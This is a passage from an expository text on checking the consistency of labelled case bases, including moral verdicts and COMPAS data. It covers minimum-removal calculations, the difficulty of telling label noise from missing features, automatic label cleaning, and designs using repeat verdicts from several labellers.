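| Dataset | Cases | Consistent (correlation) | Consistent (regression) | Landmarks |
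|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a fictional phone company | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% | 6,009 |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% | 90 |
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% | 23 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 88 |
| COMPAS, age and earlier offences only | 1,342 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 12 |
| The same, relabelled by a simple rule | 907 | 100% | 100% | 6 |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 18 |
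| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 462 |
| Welfare benefit, four features only | 32,876 | 67.3% | 66% | 5 |

The choice of directions greatly affects consistency. For the phone company's customers, changing the method of choosing them raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6% with the same labels.

Conflicts can appear even when nobody has made a mistake and no feature is missing, as they do in the welfare data, where a fixed rule generated every label from features in the data. The benefit helps pensioners visit a spouse in hospital. Under the rule, a short journey counts in favour of a claim if the spouse is an in-patient but against it if the spouse is an out-patient, so whichever direction the program assigns to distance will be wrong for many claims. When the researchers removed the three features without a clear direction and relabelled the cases by the rest of the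 rule, consistency rose to 100%. Before blaming labellers for a conflict, the maintainers of a moral case base should check that each feature always favours the same side.

COMPAS is a program used across the United States to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. The journalism organisation ProPublica published data on people COMPAS had scored in one Florida county. The researchers set aside the scores and used six facts about each person, including age, sex and number of earlier offences. The label was whether the person reoffended within two years. Only 473 of the 5,873 cases (8%) were consistent.

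A few unusual people account for much of this. One, a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences, was charged with a minor crime, spent no time in jail and then reoffended. Almost everyone else in the data looked more likely to reoffend than she did, so under the result model her case forces the label "reoffended" on about 85% of the others. The article gives the number as 4,969, although its breakdown adds up to 4,996. Of these people, 2,296 did not reoffend, so her case alone makes all of theirs inconsistent. At the other extreme, a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend, and his case conflicts with 1,765 others.

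The researchers then kept only age and number of earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the output of a simple rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. After they removed duplicates, all 907 remaining cases were consistent.

The contrast supports the caveat that van Woerkom and colleagues attach to the 8% figure. Reoffending is an event, and people don't decide whether to commit a crime by looking at what earlier offenders did, so an older woman with no record who reoffends sets no precedent for anyone else. The low figure therefore isn't evidence that anyone judged inconsistently. Moral verdicts are closer to the relabelled data, since a labeller who applies a standard should treat a stronger case at least as favourably. But the COMPAS result does show that a few outliers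 can greatly lower the consistency percentage.

### When the conflicts came from missing information

Van Woerkom later examined COMPAS's own scores in a doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), which has the same title as the article. Here a conflict means that one person is at least as risky as another on every recorded input but gets a lower score.

Many statistical programs can't produce such a conflict. They multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results, and convert the total into a score with a function that only rises or only falls. If one person is at least as high as another on every input that raises the score, and at least as low on every input that reduces it, the first person's score can't be lower. Van Woerkom proves this for generalized linear models, a large family of methods. The developers of COMPAS have said that its risk scores come from regression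 models of this kind, so the scores should be fully consistent. On the public data, all three risk scores he checked had a consistency of 0%.

Van Woerkom considers several explanations for the conflicts. He could have assigned some directions wrongly, but most of the inputs describe a person's criminal history, where the direction is fairly obvious. COMPAS might also use age in a non-linear way, as other researchers have argued. That would produce conflicts only if the effect of age changed direction at some point, because the proof requires each input to push the score one way, but not at a constant rate. Van Woerkom thinks the most likely cause is that COMPAS uses inputs missing from the public data. For example, its general reoffending score reportedly depends on a measure of drug problems. Someone with a serious drug problem could then get a higher score than a person who looks riskier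 on every recorded feature.

This is a useful example of what a missing feature can do, since a computer program doesn't lose concentration as a labeller can. Van Woerkom can't confirm the explanation, though, because the formula is secret. He also suspects that some people with long records and surprisingly low scores may account for much of the inconsistency, as the outliers did in the reoffending data.

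In another test, the conflicts helped locate a specific piece of missing information. COMPAS recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. Each risk score exists in a raw form and as a decile, which ranks the person from 1 to 10 against some reference population. Van Woerkom proves that grouping inputs into bands like these can never raise consistency, because coarser values make more cases comparable, which creates more chances for conflict. Yet the recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores and 100% consistent with the deciles.

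The problem was in the deciles. One person's raw score of 0.11 became a decile of 8, while another's higher raw score of 0.14 became a 7. That can't happen if COMPAS compares both people with the same population, so it must have used more than one. To recover the groups, van Woerkom linked each pair of assessments with incompatible conversions, then used a graph-colouring algorithm, which sorts items into groups so that no linked items share a group. It found three groups for two of the risk scores and a single group for the third. Some of the groups were more than 99.5% male, even though the algorithm had no information about sex. COMPAS had probably compared men with a separate population, which the data didn't record.

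### The fewest verdicts to remove

Maintainers can measure how much is wrong with a case base by finding the smallest number of verdicts they would have to remove to make the rest consistent. This is better than using the consistency percentage or the number of conflicting pairs, neither of which is a good measure. For example, if 399 of the 400 secrets had the verdict "permissible" and one had the verdict "wrong", that one verdict would conflict with all the others. The consistency percentage would be 0%, the same as for the actual split of 240 to 160, even though removing one verdict would make the rest consistent.

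| Split of the 400 secrets | Conflicting pairs | Consistent cases | Fewest removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 to 1 | 399 | 0% | 1 |
| 240 to 160 | 38,400 | 0% | 160 |

The answer is the size of the minority when the profiles are all the same, but it takes some calculation when they differ. Suppose the system records the severity of the harm, and nine cases about promises are alike in everything else. Greater severity favours "permissible", so a "permissible" verdict conflicts with any "wrong" verdict at the same or a higher severity.

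| Case | Severity | Verdict | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | Wrong | |
| b | 2 | Permissible | c, d, g |
| c | 3 | Wrong | b |
| d | 4 | Wrong | b |
| e | 5 | Permissible | g |
| f | 6 | Permissible | g |
| g | 7 | Wrong | b, e, f |
| h | 8 | Permissible | |
| i | 9 | Permissible | |

Six of the nine cases are in at least one of the five conflicting pairs, but removing just b and g restores consistency. The remaining verdicts are "wrong" up to severity 4 and "permissible" from 5 upwards.

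In general, we can find the smallest set of cases to remove by drawing a dot for each case and a line between any two that conflict. Two cases with the same verdict never conflict, so every line joins a "permissible" case to a "wrong" one. The dots therefore form two groups with no lines inside either, which is called a bipartite graph. Removing a case can't create a new conflict, because a conflict depends only on the two cases in it. We therefore need the smallest set of dots that includes at least one end of every line, called a minimum vertex cover.

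No one knows a fast method that always finds a minimum vertex cover in any graph, but the problem is much easier for bipartite graphs. A matching is a set of lines that have no dots in common, such as b–c and e–g. Each line in a matching requires a separate removal, so the number of removals can't be smaller than the number of lines in the largest matching. In 1931 Dénes Kőnig proved that in a bipartite graph this many removals are always enough.

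Standard algorithms find the largest matching by improving on a first attempt. In the example, an algorithm might begin by pairing b with g. That leaves c without a partner, because c conflicts only with b. The algorithm can instead pair b with c and g with e. That makes two pairs, and a third is impossible, so at least two verdicts must be removed. These algorithms can handle thousands of cases.

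The result is also the fewest errors a rule can make on the case base if it uses only the recorded features and respects their directions. The cases that such a rule gets right can't conflict with one another, so removing the cases it gets wrong restores consistency. Conversely, any consistent set of verdicts can be extended to such a rule by answering "permissible" whenever a "permissible" verdict in the set forces that answer, and "wrong" otherwise.

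The same calculation works for the reason model, because its conflicts also come in pairs with opposite verdicts, but the maintainers should first check whether stating someone's reason more fully would remove the conflict. If they trust some verdicts more than others, they can weight each one and find the removals with the smallest total weight, which is also quick to compute on a bipartite graph.

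### What the number of removals suggests

If the maintainers have recorded every relevant feature with the right direction, and all the labellers share one standard, then the number of mistaken verdicts is at least the minimum number of removals. There could be more mistakes, since a wrong verdict on a case that isn't comparable with any other causes no conflict.

A small number is consistent with occasional labelling mistakes but doesn't prove them, because a morally important feature may be rare. In the example with nine cases, g might be "wrong" because the person in danger had asked everyone to stay silent. The verdicts in the smallest set also aren't necessarily the mistaken ones. When two cases have the same profile and opposite verdicts, removing either one resolves the conflict, and in a larger group with the same profile, the calculation always removes the minority.

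A small number of removals also means little if few cases are comparable. With regression-based directions, the phone company data were 95.6% consistent, but 6,009 of the 7,010 cases were landmarks, so most labels had no support from any other case. The high consistency may mostly reflect a lack of comparisons. Shuffling the verdicts among the cases and repeating the calculation can check for this. If the shuffled data need hardly any more removals than the real data, the low number is weak evidence about the labellers.

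If many labels have to be removed, occasional slips alone are unlikely to explain the conflicts. The cause could still be a missing feature, a feature recorded too coarsely or given the wrong direction, labellers with different standards, or very careless labelling. Some removals are normal even in law. Horty and Bench-Capon cite earlier research showing that a theory rarely explains every case in a large collection, and add that assigning factors to cases may be partly subjective.

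## Why the labels alone cannot reveal the cause

The fewest-removals calculation can't tell slips from missing features. No other calculation can either if the maintainers have only the profiles and one verdict per case, because both explanations can fit such data equally well.

### Four kinds of prediction error

Meek imagines a teacher who wants a program to learn a particular rule for sorting cases. The teacher chooses the features and labels some training cases, and the program picks a rule from those it can express. A prediction error is a case where the program's answer differs from the intended rule's answer. Meek traces these errors to four kinds of fault.

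| Fault | What has gone wrong | Example from the secrets system |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A training label differs from the intended rule's answer | A labeller misses the word "not" |
| Learner | The program can express a rule that gets every training case right, but picks another | The program prefers small weights, so it plays down a factor that matters |
| Representation | The program can't express any rule that gets every training case right | Nobody recorded imminence, or the program can only add up fixed weights |
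| Boundary | The program gets a new case wrong, but gets it right after training on it | The program has never seen an {A, S} case |

To see that this list is complete, suppose the program gets a training case wrong. If any training label is mistaken, there is a mislabelling error. If all the labels are correct, either the program could have expressed a rule that fits them (a learner error) or it couldn't (a representation error). If the program instead gets a new case wrong, we can add that case to the training data with its correct label and retrain. Either the new rule fits every training case, which makes the fault a boundary error, or the program now gets a training case wrong and the first argument applies.

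The proof shows that at least one of these faults is present, but not which one is responsible. A single mistaken label anywhere in the training data is enough to complete the proof's first step.

The teacher can rule out two of the faults. Retraining on each new case removes boundary errors. Learner errors disappear if the program always finds a rule that fits the training data when it can express one. Meek proves that this holds for two standard methods, logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and nearest-neighbour classification, which copies the label of the most similar training case.

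That leaves mislabelling and representation errors, and Meek uses two cases to show that the data can't always distinguish them. One case is labelled 1 and the other 0. The same training data could arise in two ways. The intended rule may give every case a 1, in which case the second label is a mistake. Or the intended rule may depend on an unrecorded feature that has the value 5 in the first case and 7 in the second.

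Meek's remedy is to ask a person while keeping the amount they must read small. An invalidation set is a smallest possible set of labelled cases that contains a prediction error. It has at most two cases for a nearest-neighbour program. For a program that adds up weights, the limit is the number of features plus two, which is six for the four factors in the secrets system. The second limit comes from Kirchberger's 1903 theorem that if no flat boundary separates two groups of points in d dimensions, the same is true of some subset of at most d + 2 of those points. The four profiles that no set of fixed weights can label correctly ({H, P} and {A, S} permissible, {H, S} and {A, P} wrong) form an invalidation set.

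The teacher first checks the labels in the invalidation set and corrects any mistake. If the labels are all correct, the teacher adds a feature, then retrains the program and repeats the process. The method works because the teacher can look at the cases themselves, which contain more than the recorded features. It also assumes that the teacher knows the intended rule, though Meek acknowledges that in practice a teacher may be unclear about it. For the 400 secrets, any "permissible" case and any "wrong" case form an invalidation set, so the maintainers would have 38,400 pairs to choose from.

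### A hidden variable always fits

The ambiguity in Meek's example remains in larger collections. For any case base, let p(x) be the share of "permissible" verdicts among cases with profile x. Suppose each case also has a hidden number U, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and a fixed rule makes the verdict "permissible" if U is less than p(x) and "wrong" otherwise. In expectation, this rule reproduces the share of each verdict for every profile. For {H, P}, the verdict is "permissible" whenever U is below 0.6.

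U could stand for almost anything. If it ranks the harms by how soon they would happen, it is a missing feature. It could also be the labeller's tiredness, which would make the split noise, or the strictness of the labeller's moral standard. The claim that some missing feature explains the split is therefore compatible with any pattern of verdicts, so fitting this one doesn't support it. It becomes testable only when someone names the feature. If the feature is imminence, for instance, it might turn out to be equally common among the "permissible" and "wrong" cases, which would count against it as the explanation.

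Noise is just as flexible. Let π be the share of {H, P} cases that are really permissible by the labellers' shared standard. Let b be the chance that a labeller answers "permissible" when the act is really permissible, and a the chance of the same answer when the act is really wrong. The expected share of "permissible" verdicts is then

πb + (1 − π)a.

Many combinations give 0.6, including these:

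| Explanation | Really permissible | Of these, judged "permissible" | Really wrong | Of these, judged "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 400 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing feature only | 240 | 240 | 160 | 0 |
| Some of each | 250 | 225 | 150 | 15 |
| Slips in one direction | 80 | 80 | 320 | 160 |

Every row produces 240 "permissible" verdicts. In the last row, labellers never condemn a permissible act but judge half of the wrong ones permissible, so the majority verdict is wrong for most of the cases. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) give a similar example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, where a 70% share could come from a single correct answer and a 30% error rate, or from a real 70–30 split with lower error rates. Collecting one verdict on each of another million secrets would give a more precise estimate of the share of "permissible" verdicts, but it wouldn't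 rule out any of the rows.

### Irreducible relative to what?

Disagreement that even the best model can't predict isn't necessarily pure chance. Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. On the usual account, more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

But aleatoric uncertainty depends on which features are recorded. *JUCAL* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty that remains after someone knows the exact distribution of labels for each set of recorded features, and notes that measuring more features can reduce it. A verdict on an {H, P} case has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. If imminence fully explains the split, recording it reduces that uncertainty to zero without changing any verdicts.

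Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that we should call error "irreducible" only relative to the information available. We can never know that we have reached the true limit, because someone may later measure something new or measure an old feature better. Researchers disagree about how to classify the errors of an overly simple model. *Position* (2025) notes that they can count as irreducible, since more data won't remove them, or as reducible, since a better model would.

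Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a simple example to prove that the usual account of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind fails. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are separate coin tosses unrelated to the hidden one. The task is to predict the label in a second region, where it always matches the hidden result. No amount of data from the first region makes the prediction better than a guess, but one observation from the second region reveals the label. Young concludes that whether we can reduce an uncertainty depends on what kind of data we collect.

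The maintainers of the secrets system are in much the same position. Suppose they think noise and a missing feature are equally likely causes, and that each would make 60% of verdicts "permissible". Every further case with a single verdict is equally probable under both explanations, so the odds stay even no matter how many such cases they collect.

### What assumptions about noise can settle

Further assumptions can help distinguish a missing feature from label noise. For example, if the maintainers knew from other evidence that labellers slip in only 5% of cases, slips could not explain most of the 160 minority verdicts. They could estimate the rate from a profile where the right answer is beyond doubt, which Liu and colleagues call an anchor point. Suppose everyone accepts that revealing a secret is permissible in profile {H}, where it prevents serious harm and there is no reason against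 it. If labellers still answer "wrong" in 5% of those cases, that is roughly how often they condemn a permissible act.

Applying this rate to {H, P} assumes that slips are equally common there, which may be false. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) expect more errors where the features are ambiguous, and weighing a promise against a serious harm is harder than judging a harm alone. The distribution of errors also affects how much damage they do. In their simulations, a neural network tolerated a lot of evenly spread noise, but its accuracy clearly fell with only 10% or 20% noise when that noise was concentrated where it could shift the boundary between categories.

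When the rate of labeling errors is unknown, assuming that they are equally common everywhere is rarely enough to identify the most accurate rule, the one that gives the likeliest true answer for each set of features. In *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, Bakshi and Maity (2023) prove that one label per case determines this rule only when there are two possible answers and each is correct for exactly half of all cases. Nobody can check the half-and-half condition from the noisy labels alone.

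### How many verdicts per case are enough

More verdicts on the same case can replace some of these assumptions. The equation above has three unknowns (π, a and b), and one verdict per case gives one equation. Two verdicts give two equations, which is still too few, as *InstanT* (2023) shows with a similar count. Three verdicts give three equations, as many as there are unknowns.

The two explanations below show what the third verdict adds. Both assume that the labellers judge independently and share the same error rates.

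| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Really permissible | 60% | 40% |
| "Permissible" verdicts when the act is really permissible | 80% | 90% |
| "Permissible" verdicts when the act is really wrong | 30% | 40% |
| **One verdict per case:** "permissible" | 60% | 60% |
| **Two verdicts per case:** both "permissible" | 42% | 42% |
| One of each | 36% | 36% |
| Both "wrong" | 22% | 22% |
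| **Three verdicts per case:** all "permissible" | 31.8% | 33% |
| Two "permissible", one "wrong" | 30.6% | 27% |
| One "permissible", two "wrong" | 23.4% | 27% |
| All "wrong" | 14.2% | 13% |

The explanations differ on whether most of these acts are permissible, but they predict identical results when each case has one or two verdicts. With three verdicts per case, their predictions differ by at most about 14 cases in 400, while chance alone typically moves such a count by about 9. Three verdicts are therefore enough in principle to tell the explanations apart, but a real case base may be too small.

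Published results differ on the minimum number of labels per case because they make different assumptions. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per case are necessary and sufficient if the labels are independent, have the same error rates and are informative. "Informative" means that no true answer produces a pattern of labels that a weighted combination of the other answers' patterns could reproduce. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) doesn't make that last assumption and requires 2C − 1 labels per case, where C is the number of possible answers. Both results require three labels when the only possible answers are "permissible" and "wrong", but with three possible answers the second result requires five.

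*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) lets each labeller have different error rates. With three labellers, there are seven unknowns, made up of two error rates per labeller and the share of cases with each true answer. The eight possible combinations of answers provide seven independent equations, which is just enough. With two labellers, there are five unknowns and only three equations.

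However, two labellers can be enough if the cases fall into two groups that differ in how often the true answer is "permissible". Hui and Walter introduced this design in 1980, and it gives six equations for six unknowns. The maintainers could try it with {H, P} and {H, A, P} as the groups, since an authority's request probably makes more disclosures permissible. But each labeller's error rates must be the same in both groups, and the method becomes unstable if the groups' shares of permissible cases are similar.

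All of these results hold only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. If an account is misleading and everyone misreads it in the same way, the calculation will give the shared mistake as the true verdict. We also have to assume that labellers are right more often than wrong, because swapping the two answers throughout would fit the data equally well.

The three-verdict results for the secrets also assume that the hidden difference has only two values, really permissible and really wrong, but imminence and strictness come in degrees. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that when the distribution of a hidden variable can take a flexible form, more than one explanation almost always fits the observations exactly. It also proves that the differences among those explanations shrink very quickly as the number of observed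 variables grows, so collecting many verdicts per case could still give a good approximation.

### Borrowing verdicts from similar cases

Extra verdicts cost money, so some methods use labels from similar cases instead. Nguyen and colleagues generate additional labels from a case's nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues analyse a related approach, which requires each case to have the same true answer and error rates as its two nearest neighbours. In tests they cite, more than 99% of cases met this requirement with features learned from clean labels, and around 80% did with weaker features.

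A missing feature breaks this requirement. The nearest neighbours of every {H, P} case are other {H, P} cases, since their profiles match exactly. If imminence makes 60% of them permissible and 40% wrong, three randomly chosen cases have the same true answer only 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³). Verdicts from three different cases would look like three careless verdicts on one case, each with a 60% chance of being "permissible", so the method would point to noise even if nobody had made a mistake.

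### How automatic cleaning can delete correct verdicts

Confident learning, available in the software CleanLab, is a well-known method for finding mistaken labels automatically. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) describes how it works. The method trains a model on the labels and finds cases where the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is above the average probability the model predicts for that label. The method then estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong, deletes the suspect cases and retrains the model.

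A model given only the profile assigns every {H, P} case a 60% chance of being "permissible". The method marks all 160 "wrong" verdicts as suspected errors if the threshold for "permissible" is below 60%, and none of them if it is above 60%, so it can't pick out the few that might be slips. Deleting all 160 would leave 240 verdicts in perfect agreement and remove the evidence that imminence matters.

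Such methods find real errors. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports finding many in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and training better models after cleaning the data. But a photograph usually shows what someone needs to label it, whereas a short list of factors may omit what decided a moral verdict. Even with images, the results need checking. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning marked in a standard image collection matched poorly with the ones people recognised.

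*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George et al., 2025) shows how these detectors can single out a minority. In one demonstration, 90% of the cases belonged to one class and 10% to the other, with five mislabelled cases in each. The ten cases that an ordinary detector ranked as most likely to be mislabelled all came from the smaller class. Calibrating the model, so that its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, let the detector find errors in both classes and improved results on a benchmark of 19 datasets. Calibration wouldn't help with the secrets, though, because 60% is already the correct frequency for {H, P}. The paper assumes that the recorded features determine a single correct label, which is false when a feature is missing.

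Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, tested label cleaning on data known to lack important information. The labels for 870,514 apps recorded whether each had disappeared from the store, but not why. An app that its developer had withdrawn got the same label as one that Google had taken down for breaking its rules. Three different detectors all flagged the same 7,598 apps as possibly mislabeled. Deleting flagged apps never improved predictions of which apps would disappear, and the predictions got worse as the researchers deleted more apps.

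Still, flagged apps were less than half as common as expected among removals where security tools most strongly confirmed the label, so some flagged apps may have disappeared for other reasons. A model trained only on apps that all three detectors had flagged did worse than guessing on other apps, as if the usual relationship between features and labels had reversed. The method partly guarantees this reversal, since two of the detectors flag labels that contradict those of similar apps or a model's prediction. For a moral case base, it is safer to use a detector's output to choose which accounts to reread than to decide which verdicts to delete.

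### Evidence from outside the table

The maintainers can use further evidence to find out what the hidden variable U stands for. They can collect more verdicts on the same case, which keeps the facts fixed while the labellers' attention and standards vary. They can also look at the labeller's reason, since the labeller may have named the missing feature directly ("the attack was months away").

The maintainers can also describe each case more fully by going back to the written accounts and recording how soon each harm would happen, ideally using readers who don't know the verdicts. If nearly all the "permissible" cases involve a harm due within days and nearly all the "wrong" ones involve a harm months away, random slips are very unlikely to explain the split. If the timing is about the same in both groups, timing alone doesn't explain the split, although another unrecorded feature still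 might.

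## Collecting repeat verdicts on the same cases

If a labeller calls a disclosure wrong by mistake, a second labeller probably won't make the same mistake. But if the first was reacting to something in the account, such as a harm that is months away, the second can react to it too. The maintainers can therefore give each of the 400 accounts to a second labeller, who doesn't know the first verdict, and count how often the two agree.

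### Two labellers per case

Suppose the 60–40 split is pure noise, so that every verdict on an {H, P} case has a 60% chance of being "permissible" whatever else the account contains. Two independent labellers will both answer "permissible" in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6) and both answer "wrong" in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they will agree on 52% of the cases, or 208 out of 400.

Suppose a hidden feature makes 62.5% of the disclosures permissible and the rest wrong, and each labeller errs 10% of the time. "Permissible" verdicts still make up 60% of the total (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1), so with one verdict per case, the data look the same as under pure noise. But the two labellers agree whenever both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both are mistaken (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree on 82% of the cases, or 328.

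Pure noise would produce 208 agreements on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.52 × 0.48), or about 10. A count of 328 is 12 standard deviations above that average, and the chance of noise producing it is less than one in a billion billion billion. Much weaker signals would also be detectable, since noise produces 228 or more agreements only about once in 40 attempts.

The agreement expected by chance depends on how lopsided the split is, so it helps to convert agreement into a correlation. This is 0 when one labeller's verdict doesn't help to predict the other's and 1 when the two always match. If both labellers answer "permissible" equally often, the correlation is the agreement above chance divided by the most it could be:

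(0.82 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.625.

The usual definition, covariance divided by variance, gives the same answer. The covariance between the two verdicts is 0.625 × 0.375 × (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.15, and the variance of a single verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the ratio is 0.625. (This equals the share of permissible disclosures only by coincidence.) In this example, 62.5% of the variance in the verdicts comes from differences between the cases.

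Agreement near 52% could come from careless labelling or from consistent disagreement between labellers. If 60% of labellers always allow a promise to be broken to prevent serious harm and 40% never do, two labellers picked at random agree 52% of the time, even though nobody has made a mistake. To tell the two explanations apart, some labellers have to judge the same case twice.

### Four sources of variation

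Verdicts on cases with the same profile can vary for four reasons. One person may answer differently on different occasions. Some people may be stricter than others about every case with that profile. One person may have a lasting reaction to a particular case that others don't share, perhaps because the case resembles something in that person's life. The cases may also differ in a way that affects everyone who reads them. Only this last reason, variation between cases within a profile, points to a missing feature.

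Three comparisons are enough to separate the four sources. The table shows how often two verdicts would match in each comparison if a single source explained the whole 60–40 split.

| Source of the split | Two labellers, same case | One labeller, same case twice | One labeller, two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion: every verdict is a matter of chance | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Person: 60% of labellers always answer "permissible" | 52% | 100% | 100% |
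| Person-by-case: each labeller has a fixed personal view of each case | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Case within profile: a hidden feature decides, with no slips | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Real data will probably mix all four. Suppose two labellers agree on 66.4% of cases, one labeller's verdicts on two different cases match 59.2% of the time, and a labeller who sees the same case again repeats the verdict 83.2% of the time. By the same conversion as before, the correlations are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.65. Two labellers' verdicts on one case share only the case, so differences between cases account for 30% of the variance. One labeller's verdicts on two cases share only the person, so differences between people account for 15%. Two verdicts by one labeller on one case share everything except the occasion, so subtracting 0.30 and 0.15 from 0.65 leaves 20% for person-by-case reactions. The remaining 35% comes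 from the occasion. The 15% for the person concerns the labellers' standards and doesn't bear on whether a feature is missing.

A practical schedule would have 40 labellers judge 30 cases each, so that every case gets verdicts from three people. Two weeks later, each labeller would judge ten of those cases again, which gives one repeat for every case and 1,600 verdicts in total. Each labeller needs several cases from the profile, because otherwise a strict labeller looks the same as a lenient one who disliked a single case.

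Researchers also have to assign cases to labellers at random. Suppose a strict team judges half of the cases and always answers "wrong", while a lenient team judges the other half and always answers "permissible". Labellers from the same team will agree on every case, so a hidden feature will seem to separate the two halves, even though the only difference is which team judged them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* warns that the sources of variation can be impossible to separate when there are few labellers, few repeats or little overlap in the cases they judge. It recommends having the same people judge the same items more than once.

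The maintainers must make all these comparisons within a profile. Suppose labellers answer "permissible" for 95% of {H} cases and 5% of {P} cases, and verdicts within each profile vary only by chance. If the two profiles are equally common, two labellers agree on a case 90.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the overall split. Their verdicts have a correlation of 0.81, but all of it comes from features the system already records.

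The mixture can vary between labelling tasks. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* analyses data from *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which four people decided whether one sentence follows from another in 500 pairs and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged whether each label and its reason made sense, without knowing who had written them. On the statistical model's scale, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, and 0.23 from particular judges being more or less likely to accept particular colleagues' labels. The estimate for judges is rough because there were only four of them.

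In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), people rated emojis that language models had produced for sentences. The rater's identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variation and item difficulty for only 7.3%. Another 22.9% came from particular raters' reactions to particular items, and 32.6% was leftover noise. If verdicts within a moral profile varied in the same way, the maintainers would learn more by asking about the labellers than by searching the accounts for a missing feature.

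### What a third labeller adds

Two verdicts per case can show that the cases differ but, as explained earlier, estimating how many disclosures are permissible requires a third. In the explanation above, 62.5% were permissible and labellers erred equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that only 50% are permissible, and labellers condemn 1.3% of the permissible disclosures and excuse 21.3% of the wrong ones. The expected results under the two explanations are the same with two labellers per case but differ with three.

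| Verdicts on 400 cases | Pure noise | Hidden feature, equal slips | Hidden feature, lenient slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two labellers:** both "permissible" | 144 | 204 | 204 |
| One of each | 192 | 72 | 72 |
| Both "wrong" | 64 | 124 | 124 |
| **Three labellers:** all "permissible" | 86 | 182 | 194 |
| Two "permissible", one "wrong" | 173 | 65 | 29 |
| One "permissible", two "wrong" | 115 | 43 | 79 |
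| All "wrong" | 26 | 110 | 98 |

If labellers sometimes excuse a wrong disclosure but almost never condemn a permissible one, most split cases will have one "permissible" vote. If they err equally often in both directions, more split cases will have two such votes, because more of the disclosures are permissible. The expected counts differ by 36 cases in each of the two middle rows, several times the chance variation. The third verdict separates the explanations much better here than in the earlier example because these labellers err less often.

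The third verdict also makes the sorting more accurate. If each labeller errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time, so the expected number of wrongly sorted cases falls from 40 to 11. The maintainers can then look for the feature by comparing two groups with fewer misplaced cases.

More labellers help less when the cases differ less. If r is the correlation between two labellers, then the share of the variance in the average of n verdicts that comes from the cases is

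r / (r + (1 − r)/n).

When r is 0.625, the reliability of the labellers' average verdict rises from 0.625 with one labeller to 0.83 with three. When r is 0.3, three labellers reach only 0.56, and it takes ten to pass 0.8. *Two Emojis of Difference* uses a longer formula of this kind, with separate terms for items and raters, to estimate how reliably its three raters could tell the language models apart. The result was 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out each rater in turn changed which model came first in two of the three cases.

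### Swapping verdicts between matched cases

The agreement calculation works well for 400 cases with one profile, but many case bases have only a few cases in each. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a test that can use as few as two cases per profile. They designed it to find out whether experts who predict outcomes use information that an algorithm doesn't have. The test, called ExpertTest, has four steps:

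1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the expert's mistaken predictions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction made for the other. Count the mistakes again, and repeat this step many times.
4. Work out how often the shuffled predictions did at least as well as the real ones, with a coin toss to settle ties. This share is the p-value, the probability that the expert would have done so well by luck.

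If the expert used only the recorded features, then which prediction went with which of two cases with identical records is a matter of chance. Swapping the two predictions is then as likely to remove mistakes as to add them. If swaps nearly always add mistakes, the expert could tell apart cases that look the same in the records.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score for these patients combines nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and heart failure, but leaves out others, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

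The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, but only about 42% of all patients went on to have one of these outcomes, so the doctors' decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the doctors were being cautious. They sent home only about 1% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the rule would have sent home 27%.

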